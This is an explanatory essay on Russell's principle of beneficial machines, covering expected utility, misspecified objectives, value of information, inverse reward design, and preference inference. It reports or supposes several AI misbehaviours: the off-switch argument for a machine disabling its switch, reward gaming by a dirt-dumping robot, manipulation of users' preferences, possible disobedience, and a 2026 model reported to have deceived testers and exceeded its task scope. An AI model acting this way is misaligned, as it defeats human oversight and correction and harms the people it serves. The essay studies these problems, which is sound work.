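# Russell's principle of beneficial machines: pursuing human objectives while uncertain what they are

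## Machines that pursue fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that engineers build machines that serve human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. He presented this principle of beneficial machines to general readers in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. It is a reaction against the usual way of building artificial intelligence (AI), in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it as given. That approach rests on a theory of rational choice much older than computers.

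### Agents and expected utility

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) applies the word to people, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. An objective is the standard by which an agent's actions count as successful, such as reaching a destination or maximizing a quantity.

Actions rarely have certain results, so a theory of rational action has to deal with chance. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed averaging the values of the possible outcomes, giving each a weight equal to its probability. In the eighteenth the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money, the usual measure of value, with utility, a number for how much an outcome matters to the person concerned. Together these ideas give the expected utility of an action:

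expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

A traveller who must catch a flight can take the motorway or the train. The motorway brings a comfortable, punctual arrival (utility 100) with probability 0.8 and a traffic jam and missed flight (utility 0) with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The train is crowded but always on time, with utility 85, so the rational traveller takes the train. If the risk of a jam fell to 0.1, the motorway's expected utility would rise to 90 and driving would be the rational choice. At the original risk, taking the train is not a mistake, even though the motorway is clear on most days and the traveller would have done better by car. Russell and Norvig (1995) make the same point in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, with a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed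 by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational, given what the pedestrian could know.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation. They listed conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. One condition, transitivity, is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. They proved that any agent meeting all the conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

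AI began as a field at about this time, and researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thought, but rationality became the standard approach. On this view, a machine is intelligent, in Russell's wording, "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article for the magazine Science Focus, Russell says researchers took a reasonable account of human intelligence and applied it to machines unchanged. But machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, so somebody has to supply them.

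### The standard model

In what Russell calls the standard model, people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. In planning, the objective is a goal plus a cost for each step, and the program searches for the sequence of steps that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost, as a navigation program does with roads. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions numerically. The same pattern appears well beyond AI, where control engineers minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare.

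Reinforcement learning usually describes the machine's problem as a Markov decision process. In the textbook's vacuum-cleaner world, for example, a robot stands on one of two squares, each clean or dirty, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. In each state the robot can move left, move right or suck up dirt. A table gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The process also has a reward function, which assigns points at each step, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a point now counts as 1, a point one step later as 0.9 and a point two steps later as 0.81. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Solving the process means finding a policy, a choice of action for every state, that maximizes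 the expected discounted total.

A machine may also be unsure what state the world is in. The standard tool for this is Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities held before seeing some evidence (the prior) into new ones (the posterior). It multiplies each possibility's prior by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% probability that a square is dirty, and its sensor signals dirt on 90% of dirty squares but also on 20% of clean ones. If the sensor signals dirt, "dirty" has weight 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and "clean" has 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the posterior probability of dirt is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%. A second, independent dirt signal would raise it to about 90%.

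AI researchers began using probability in earnest in the 1980s. Russell observes that they applied it to uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but still assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly.

### The case against a fixed objective

In a board game, it is safe to assume that the machine's objective is complete, because the rules define winning. Elsewhere, people seldom manage to state everything they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food. A designer of automated taxis has to weigh speed, safety, comfort, fuel, traffic law and profit, several of which conflict, and any such list is likely to be missing something.

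Russell and Norvig warned about this in a footnote to the first edition of their textbook, in 1995. They predicted that a clever cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it picks up would bring in a load of dirt each morning. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose both squares start dirty, each action takes a minute, and the shift lasts eight hours. One robot cleans both squares and stops. The other stays on its first square, alternately sucking up the dirt and dumping it.

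| Robot | One point per load of dirt collected | One point per clean square per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then stops | 2 | 958 |
| Cleans and dumps on one square | 240 | 240 |

The dumping robot wins by 240 to 2 on the first measure but loses badly on the second, which is close to the textbook's suggested repair. A robot too crude to discover dumping would have left a clean floor under either measure, so the faulty objective did damage only once the robot was good enough at pursuing it. An optimiser will sacrifice any amount of what its objective omits for a small gain in what the objective counts, and it finds more ways to do this as its search improves.

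The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger decades earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener warned that where people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

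The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from the 2019 book, accepts this but denies that the understanding would help. The machine may predict the harm accurately, but if its objective doesn't include that harm, the prediction doesn't change which plan scores best. Russell's answer holds for any machine that fits the standard model exactly. It would fail for a machine that used its understanding of people to work out what they had meant, but such a machine would no longer be pursuing a fixed objective.

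The argument's last premise is that a capable machine has reason to resist interference. Suppose a machine scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so disabling the switch is better whenever doing so lowers the score by less than 0.1. Russell argues that self-preservation is a subgoal of almost any objective, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have both suggested that machines will lack such drives unless people build them in, but the machine in this example has reason to disable the switch even though survival itself adds nothing to its score.

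The premise requires a machine that can represent its own off switch and do something about it. The vacuum robot, with eight states and three actions, can do neither. Russell has far more capable systems in mind, and for those the reasoning is hard to fault as long as the objective is fixed. Russell's proposed remedy, an off-switch argument for machines uncertain of their objective, drops that condition. In *If We Succeed*, Russell goes further and calls a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable" under the standard model. That is a forecast about what people will build and deploy, which the premises alone don't establish.

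### Do recommenders change their users?

Russell's favourite present-day example is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees. A system designed to maximise clicks can get more of them by learning what people like. Russell argues that it can also get more by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. In Science Focus, Russell states as fact that such algorithms have moved the politics of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes. In a set of slides, Russell concludes that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome".

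This claim is about both an incentive and history. A system has the incentive only if its objective includes future clicks and it can learn how its recommendations change users. In a Markov decision process, this means that the user's tastes must be part of the state and the discount factor must be above 0. A system that maximises only the next click gains nothing from changing users' tastes, though it may change them by accident.

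The best recent evidence partly supports Russell's account of the history, because it shows that a feed algorithm can change political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the shift to the algorithm, which promoted more conservative content and less from traditional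 media, and to the activist accounts that users then began to follow. Their explanation doesn't require users to become more predictable.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. Recommending more partisan videos had no detectable polarizing effect. However, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, while Russell's claim concerns years of exposure. A separate experiment on X, which moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed, did affect polarization. A specialist commenting for the Science Media Centre in Spain cautioned that it had measured short-term effects during the most heated phase of the 2024 election.

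Political attitudes are only indirect evidence of how predictable people are. A narrowing of what people choose to watch or buy would be more direct evidence, but findings on this conflict. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including some in which recommenders broadened individual choices and others in which they narrowed them.

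Russell's example is more convincing as a case of an incomplete objective. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. They trace the problem to the assumption that what users do reveals what they want. If that is right, a system that maximises engagement has the wrong objective even if it never changes anyone's mind.

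### Correcting the objective afterwards

A practical answer to most of these examples is to look at the result, fix the objective and run the machine again. The textbook does this when it switches from rewarding dirt collected to rewarding clean floors. Russell accepts that this approach has worked so far, but attributes its success to the machines having been stupid. It will probably stop working once a machine is more capable than its designers, because a machine that can foresee the correction has the incentive already described to prevent it. Russell compares trying to "just switch it off" with trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

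Wiener had a different reason for doubt, which applies even if the machine doesn't resist. Machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may come long after it would have been useful. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the machines at any time in those six months but didn't know there was a reason to.

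Even a prompt correction may not undo the effects a machine has already had. In the X experiment, people who moved from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one showed no matching shift in their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm.

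## What makes a machine beneficial

Russell's remedy still judges machines by whether they achieve objectives, but uses our objectives instead of their own. *Human Compatible* defines both humans and machines as intelligent insofar as their actions are likely to achieve their own objectives. It defines machines as beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

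People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, argues Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and machines are not.

### The three principles

The idea dates from a winter evening in 2014. According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell was on the Paris Metro, on the way to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support moments like that one. Designers would have to stop handing a machine an objective and stepping back. In the 2019 book the idea became three principles:

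1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell took a few years to settle on the wording of the principles. His January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, called them "three simple ideas", used "human values" where the book has "human preferences", and described behaviour as only the "best source" of information. By 2019, slides for another talk with the same title used "preferences" and called behaviour "the source".

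The change from "values" to "preferences" matters because "values" had led people to think that Russell wanted to install a moral outlook in machines. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage of the book in which Russell explains that "value" in economics and AI means roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". "Preferences" has weaker moral connotations. Calling behaviour the "ultimate" source also matters, because if it were merely the best source, a designer might look for a better one, such as a list of approved values. As the ultimate source, behaviour covers nearly everything. Russell counts as behaviour what people choose, leave undone, order, request and permit, along with the things and institutions they have made, so even a law code is evidence about preferences.

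### Degrees of benefit, and whose probabilities

The phrase "to the extent" makes benefit a matter of degree, which requires a baseline. If a patient's expected utility is 50 without an assistant, 60 with assistant A, 80 with B and 40 with C, then A and B benefit the patient, B more than A, and C does harm. The definition specifies no baseline, but the 2017 slides do. The theorem Russell hopes for is that the human is better off with the robot than without it.

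Because the definition treats benefit as a matter of degree, it also sets no fixed limit on danger. Suppose a machine brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.999 and a loss of 5,000 with probability 0.001. Its expected benefit is 9.99 − 5 = 4.99, so it counts as beneficial. If the person regards the same disaster as a loss of 20,000, the expected benefit falls to 9.99 − 20 = −10.01. With the gain and probabilities fixed, the definition rules the machine out only if the disaster is bad enough for the people concerned.

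The phrase "can be expected" means that an action is judged by its expected benefit rather than by how it happens to turn out. Suppose a medical assistant doubles a patient's dose for no good reason. There is a 5% chance that the patient has an undetected infection that the larger dose would cure, a gain of 100. There is a 95% chance that the larger dose only does damage, a loss of 40. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 40 = −33. If the patient turns out to have the infection, the result will be good, but doubling the dose was still a harmful thing to do.

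That verdict depends on the 5% chance of infection, and the definition leaves open whose probability to use. If the machine's own estimate counted, a faulty assistant that put the chance of infection at 60% would score 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 = +44 and count as beneficial because of its error. If the full facts counted, the lucky dose would count as beneficial. A rougher definition of intelligence later in Russell's book includes the words "given what it has perceived", which suggests judging an act on the evidence available at the time.

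Evidence still needs interpreting. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards rising concentrations of glucose, which normally leads it to food. Russell imagines an environment in which every such trail ends in phenol, a poison, and the bacterium keeps following them. It perceives the same thing in both environments, but following the trail is a good bet only in its usual one. The most workable reading is that a machine's actions should be judged by the odds a well-informed observer would give on the machine's evidence. People then judge whether the machine is beneficial, and its confidence in itself doesn't settle the question.

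### Preferences over complete futures

In technical terms, Russell defines "our objectives" as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is everything that happens from now on, and a lottery is a gamble among several such futures, each with its own probability.

The gambles are needed because a ranking alone is not enough to choose an action. Suppose a patient ranks full recovery after surgery above living with the illness, and living with the illness above dying in the operation. That ranking doesn't determine whether to operate when the chance of success is 95%. If recovery has a utility of 100 and death has a utility of 0, a patient who is indifferent between living with the illness and an operation with a 90% chance of success gives living with the illness a utility of 90. An operation with a 95% chance of success has an expected utility of 95, so this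 patient should have it. For a more cautious patient who is indifferent only at 98%, living with the illness has a utility of 98, so that patient should decline it.

The preferences are over complete futures because what a person wants now may conflict with what they want for the rest of their life. For example, a student may want to watch another episode late at night but also want to pass an exam at nine the next morning. An assistant that considered only the present wish would play the episode, while one that served the student's preferences would compare a future with the episode and a worse exam result to one without the episode and with a better result. It might still play the episode if the student cares little about the exam.

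Russell sees the same conflict at the scale of a civilisation. People might prefer a future in which humanity stays vigorous and manages its own affairs, and machines that had learned this preference might leave those affairs to people. But effort is tiring, so people might shortsightedly design machines that help slightly too much.

We can picture such preferences by imagining someone who watches films of whole possible lives and chooses between them. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, objects that there are too many possible lives for a person to picture, or even for a computer to compare without simplifying. This is correct about computation, and any real machine will have to work with summaries, but it is less damaging to the definition. A chess player prefers winning to losing without having surveyed every possible game, and a person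 can likewise prefer futures in which their children are safe. The harder problem is whether people have a settled preference between futures they have never thought about.

Russell's proposal belongs to a wider family of views and relies on two theses that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists together. The first, which the paper calls "preference matching", is that a machine is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility.

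### Orders, desires, welfare and moral codes

A machine that serves preferences treats a command as information about what the speaker wants, rather than simply obeying it. In the 2019 slides, Russell gives the example of "fetch some coffee", from which a robot can infer that coffee is probably worth more to the speaker than the robot would otherwise have assumed, other things being equal. The robot may know very little about the speaker's other preferences, but this does little harm as long as it leaves everything else as it found it.

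A beneficial machine treats an order as evidence of what a person wants, which matters when the person may regret the order. Suppose a man tells his assistant, after a painful separation, to delete every photograph of the marriage. Suppose also that 10% of people in his position would still want the pictures gone a year later, and that 80% of them give such an order. Of the 90% who would regret it, 10% give the order anyway. By Bayes' rule, the order raises the probability that his wish will last from 10% to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 47%. Because deletion is permanent, the assistant can instead move the photographs to a folder that he can erase later. This is a minor inconvenience if his wish lasts, and it saves the photographs if it doesn't.

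The same reasoning could justify disobedience. If the assistant still put the probability that the man wants his photographs deleted at 2% after hearing the order, the definition would favour refusing. If he did want them deleted, he would have to persuade the assistant. Russell expects uncertainty to prevent this, because a machine unsure of people's objectives will ask permission, accept correction and let them switch it off. But the definition alone doesn't guarantee such deference, which depends on how uncertain the machine is and what it can still learn.

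The machine also should not acquire the desires it serves. A robot should fetch its owner's coffee without wanting coffee. If it copied the desire "I want coffee", it would compete with its owner for the last cup. Copying the human desire to stay alive would be much worse, since it would give the robot its own reason to stop people from switching it off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares the arrangement to employment. An employer has to offer incentives because employees have their own interests, whereas the robot "has no interests of its own". Designers would have to ensure this, because a machine that learned by imitating people could pick up some of their desires by accident.

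Serving people's preferences also differs from promoting their welfare regardless of what they prefer. Suppose a climber is planning an ascent that carries a 1% risk of death. A machine designed to protect the climber's health would try to prevent the ascent. But if the climber assigns a utility of 100 to a life that includes the ascent, 80 to a life without it, and 0 to death, then attempting it has an expected utility of 99, and a machine serving the climber's preferences would help plan the route. The same machine would advise against going if the climber valued staying at home at 99.5.

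Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose a machine can talk a woman out of her ambitions and leave her content to sit at home. She now rates an active life at 80 and an idle one at 10, but once persuaded she would rate the idle life at 100. A machine that served her present preferences would leave her alone, since 80 is more than 10. A machine that maximised contentment would persuade her, and so would one that served whatever preferences she ended up with, since 100 is more than 80. "Our objectives" could mean either her present preferences or her eventual ones. Russell acknowledges the danger that a machine will mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares it to propaganda. To exclude this, the definition needs a further condition about preferences that the machine itself has shaped.

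Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) says Russell's principles echo Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942. But Asimov's laws are duties for fictional robots, while Russell's principles don't list right and wrong acts. In the passage that Gardels reprints, Russell says "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He says a machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, if necessary with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

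Suppose a woman with dementia asks every evening where her husband is, and he died years ago. A carer robot that must never deceive will tell her each time that he is dead, while one programmed to put comfort first will lie. Under Russell's principles, the answer depends on what the woman herself would want, because some people would want the truth even then and others would be horrified by the cruelty. Russell doesn't claim that machines will resolve such dilemmas correctly, but he argues that they could get most of them wrong without catastrophe.

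Designers still build in some moral judgements. The 2019 slides propose to "zero out" preferences such as sadism and envy, so that a machine gives no weight to one person's wish that another should suffer. Few people would object to this choice, but it is a moral one. Russell's contrast with a moral code is clearest when a choice affects one person, and it weakens when the machine must decide whose preferences count.

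### The standard model as a special case

Russell doesn't say that machines should never have a known objective. Let θ, the reward parameter, stand for the unknown quantity that fixes which reward function is the human's. A machine that doesn't know θ can weigh an action like this:

expected benefit = sum over possible θ of (probability of θ × value of the action if θ is correct)

If the machine is certain of one θ, the terms for every other θ disappear and it maximises that one reward function, as in the standard model. Russell calls this an "extreme special case". It is appropriate only when people can completely and correctly state every objective that the machine's actions could affect.

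Whether an objective is complete depends on what the machine can do. Winning at chess is a complete objective only for a program that can do nothing but move the pieces. If the same program could also send messages over the internet, it might win by threatening its opponent, which the objective doesn't rule out.

Russell's machine has a fixed aim, which is to satisfy human preferences, but it only partly knows what those preferences are. The 2017 slides say that the robot "isn't given an objective", which seems to conflict with the first principle, where this aim is stated. Uncertainty alone does not take a machine outside the standard model. If the machine could never learn more about those preferences, it could average the possibilities into one definite objective. According to Russell, the new model differs because the machine keeps receiving information about human preferences while it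 runs.

### What "provably beneficial" promises

Russell often describes the goal as "provably beneficial" AI. In the programme set out in the 2017 slides, researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They then try to prove that a human is better off with any robot that solves F, and gradually make F more realistic. This is a more modest aim than guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong, which "provably beneficial" can seem to promise.

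A proof that a robot is beneficial concerns expected benefit, so a robot that satisfies it can still do harm in a particular case. The proof also depends on its assumptions. Russell reports that, under certain conditions, a robot that solves the problem of pursuing human objectives while uncertain what they are has "nonnegative value to humans". A robot that does nothing would meet this standard, since nonnegative includes zero. The conditions concern the robot's prior over human reward functions, including which ones it treats as possible.

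The theorem covers only robots that solve F, so somebody still has to show that a given machine does. That may be harder than proving the theorem if the machine's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. A proof also would not stop anyone from deploying a different machine. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement because the world has controlled malicious software so poorly.

The word "provably" is still useful. The 2017 slides give the example of a civil engineer, who says "I design bridges" rather than "I design bridges that don't fall down" because not falling down is part of what makes something a bridge. Russell wants benefit to humans to be part of the definition of AI in the same way. An engineer's calculations can be wrong about the soil or traffic, but they specify what the bridge was designed to bear, and other people can check them.

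### Why Russell regrets "alignment"

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal testing and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

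In an interview with The Information the following week, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the conversation, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible"), gives more of the argument. Russell first spoke of aligning machines' goals with people's in 2014 and now regrets the term. It has led people to think that the only solution is a machine that matches humans perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which Russell considers unattainable. Russell also rejects the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

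Russell has spent a decade promoting provably beneficial machines, and his view that they need not be perfectly aligned follows from the second principle. A perfectly aligned machine would be certain of the correct θ. It would be the standard model with the right objective specified, and Russell has argued all along that people can't specify it. A machine can be beneficial with far less knowledge. A household robot that knows its owner wants the kitchen cleaned, but is unsure about nearly everything else, can clean the kitchen, leave the papers on the table alone and ask about the half-eaten cake. "Value alignment" was Russell's own phrase, and a heading in the 2017 slides, so he is partly responsible for the misunderstanding that a beneficial machine must be perfectly aligned.

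For now, Russell wants governments to certify AI models before they reach the market, as they do passenger aircraft. He prefers this to the slowdown that Anthropic's leadership has proposed.

The cancelled model behaved in ways its makers didn't want, which supports Russell's worry more than his diagnosis that the cause is a fixed, badly specified objective. The reports don't trace the model's deception to such an objective, and OpenAI had not built the model to test Russell's principles. The company found the fault before release and withheld the model, so the ordinary method of inspecting the result and correcting it worked in this case.

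## When uncertainty about the objective changes behaviour

Uncertainty about human preferences changes what a machine does only if the machine can still learn more about them. Otherwise, as Russell concedes, it can simply pursue the average of the possible objectives.

### Averaging out the uncertainty

Suppose a machine thinks two objectives equally likely and has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Value under objective 1 | Value under objective 2 | Average |
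|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| B | −6 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The machine does best on average with C. A second machine, built on the standard model, is certain that A and B are worth 2 and C is worth 3. It also picks C, so nobody could tell the two machines apart by watching them. The same holds for plans with many steps and any number of possible objectives. A plan's expected value is a weighted sum, so averaging the objectives and then scoring the plan gives the same total as scoring the plan under each objective and then averaging the scores.

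The equivalence fails when the machine can learn about the objective before it acts. Suppose it can ask the person which objective is correct, the person answers truthfully, and the machine loses 1 unit of value by asking. The uncertain machine can then take whichever of A and B is worth 10, so asking is worth 9, compared with 3 for taking C immediately. The machine with the averaged objective gains nothing from asking, because its values for the three actions stay the same whatever the person replies. If it asked, it would lose 1 unit and still take C.

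Evidence can come in other forms, such as the person opening a particular cupboard or reaching for the off switch. Expecting evidence can also change what the machine does before the evidence arrives. If taking C would use up the materials for A and B, and the machine can learn the objective from the person tomorrow with no downside, it should wait.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the difference that evidence makes to the best available choice:

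value of information = average over possible answers of (value of the best action given that answer) − value of the best action now

In the example this is 10 − 3 = 7, so the machine should ask if asking reduces the value of the outcome by less than 7. If asking reduced the value by 8, the machine would be left with 2, so it should take C instead.

An unreliable answer is worth less. If the person's answer is correct with probability q, acting on it is worth 10q − 6(1 − q), or 16q − 6.

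| Chance that the answer is correct | Value of acting on it | Value of information | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 80% | 6.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 60% | 3.6 | 0.6 | No |
| 55% | 2.8 | 0 | No |

If the person's answer is correct 55% of the time, the machine would take C whatever the person said, so asking has no benefit. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, it is worthwhile only when the answer is correct more than 62.5% of the time.

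A machine that has a good idea of the objective also gains less from asking. If it is 95% sure of objective 1, A is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.2. A perfect answer would add only 0.8, so the machine should act without asking, even though it will be wrong one time in twenty.

Free information never makes the expected result worse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof of this well-known fact. Whatever answer the machine gets, it can still take the action it would have taken without asking, so choosing the best action for each answer can't do worse on average. The expected result improves only if some answer would change the machine's choice. The proof assumes that the same actions remain available and that the machine has the right probabilities for the answers.

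A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value. If the person has eight equally likely favourite colours, learning which is right removes as much uncertainty as three yes-or-no answers, but it doesn't help the machine choose between A, B and C. Learning the objective removes only as much uncertainty as one yes-or-no answer, yet it has a value of 7. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared choosing questions by value with choosing them by uncertainty removed, using ambiguous queries, a small language model and simulated users. The program that calculated value reached its best score for correct answers, 0.55 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. The program that tried to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The scores are close, so the main benefit was that users had fewer questions to answer.

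When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the value-based program also asked fewer questions. This is sensible if mistakes are easy to undo, but it would be a poor policy for deleting files.

### A written objective as evidence

A machine can also learn from an objective that people have written down, even if they wrote it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function for those. After she deploys it, the robot comes across lava, which her reward function scores arbitrarily. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

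Inverse reward design starts with an assumption about how Alice writes reward functions. The better a reward function would make the robot behave in the surroundings she has in mind, judged by what she really wants, the more likely she is to write it:

probability of writing a reward function ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those surroundings)

β measures Alice's skill. When β is 0, she writes a reward function at random, and when β is high, she nearly always writes one of the best. This makes her noisily rational, meaning she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value.

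Suppose β is 1 and Alice can either penalise grass in the robot's reward function or ignore it. A robot with the penalty takes the dirt path, and one without it crosses the lawn. If Alice cares about the grass, the path is worth 5 to her and the lawn 3, so she includes the penalty with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If she doesn't care, the path is still worth 5 but the lawn, which is quicker, is worth 6, so the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁶), or 27%. If the robot starts with even odds that she cares, finding the penalty raises its estimate to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

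The robot learns nothing about lava this way. None of the routes Alice had in mind crosses any, so the behaviour she wanted has the same value whether lava is harmless or disastrous. Even if her reward function scores lava at zero, the robot should keep its initial odds that lava is dangerous.

Uncertainty about whether lava is bad may not be enough to keep a robot out of it. Suppose the robot thinks that crossing lava might add 20, add nothing or subtract 20, all equally likely. A shortcut across the lava is otherwise worth 10, and the way round is worth 8. The shortcut is still worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximises expected value takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and used a more cautious rule, in which the robot drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and judged each route by its worst score among them. Under that rule the shortcut scores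 −10, so the robot goes round. A robot that maximises expected value would avoid the lava only if it began with a strong enough suspicion that lava was bad.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In one version the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test one mistook lava for the target and the other mistook it for grass. A robot that took its reward function literally could be drawn to the lava, whereas the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Inverse reward design still steered it away from lava about as well as when it had ready-made terrain labels. Both the method and the literal reading did worse when the robot first classified each square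 as dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for the target.

The cautious rule would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. In the shortcut example, a robot that learned the true value of lava would get 30, 10 or 8, an average of 16. Even after subtracting 1 for asking, it would do much better than by always going round. The robot would still have to consider a reward function close to the true one as a possibility.

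### What the state of the world reveals

People leave evidence of their preferences without writing them down, for example by arranging their houses partly as they like them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring preferences from such evidence. In one example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a fragile vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been careful with it.

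Suppose Alice has a 20% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. The probability that the vase survives 20 crossings is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, if she doesn't care, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if she does. If the robot starts with even odds that she cares, seeing the vase intact after 20 crossings raises that probability to about 99%. Seeing it intact after one crossing would raise it to only 55%.

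The algorithm does this for whole histories. For each candidate reward function, it sums the probabilities of all the ways a noisily rational Alice could have produced the present state. It searches for the reward function that makes this state most likely, and the robot then combines that function with the instructions it was given.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in several small grid worlds, alongside a robot that took its instructions literally and two that received a penalty for side effects. One penalty, for any departure from the present state, led the robot to break a moving toy train immediately to keep it in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the train alone. In another test, that robot had no instructions, but saw two apples in a basket near some trees and began picking more. It also replaced the train's battery, although its instructions mentioned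 only the door, because one battery had gone and the train was still running. Both penalties discouraged this useful change.

The method failed when the robot knew where Alice had started and the vase was in a part of the room she would never have crossed. The robot learned nothing from the intact vase and broke it. When the robot was unsure where she had started, it considered routes on which she would have come across the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

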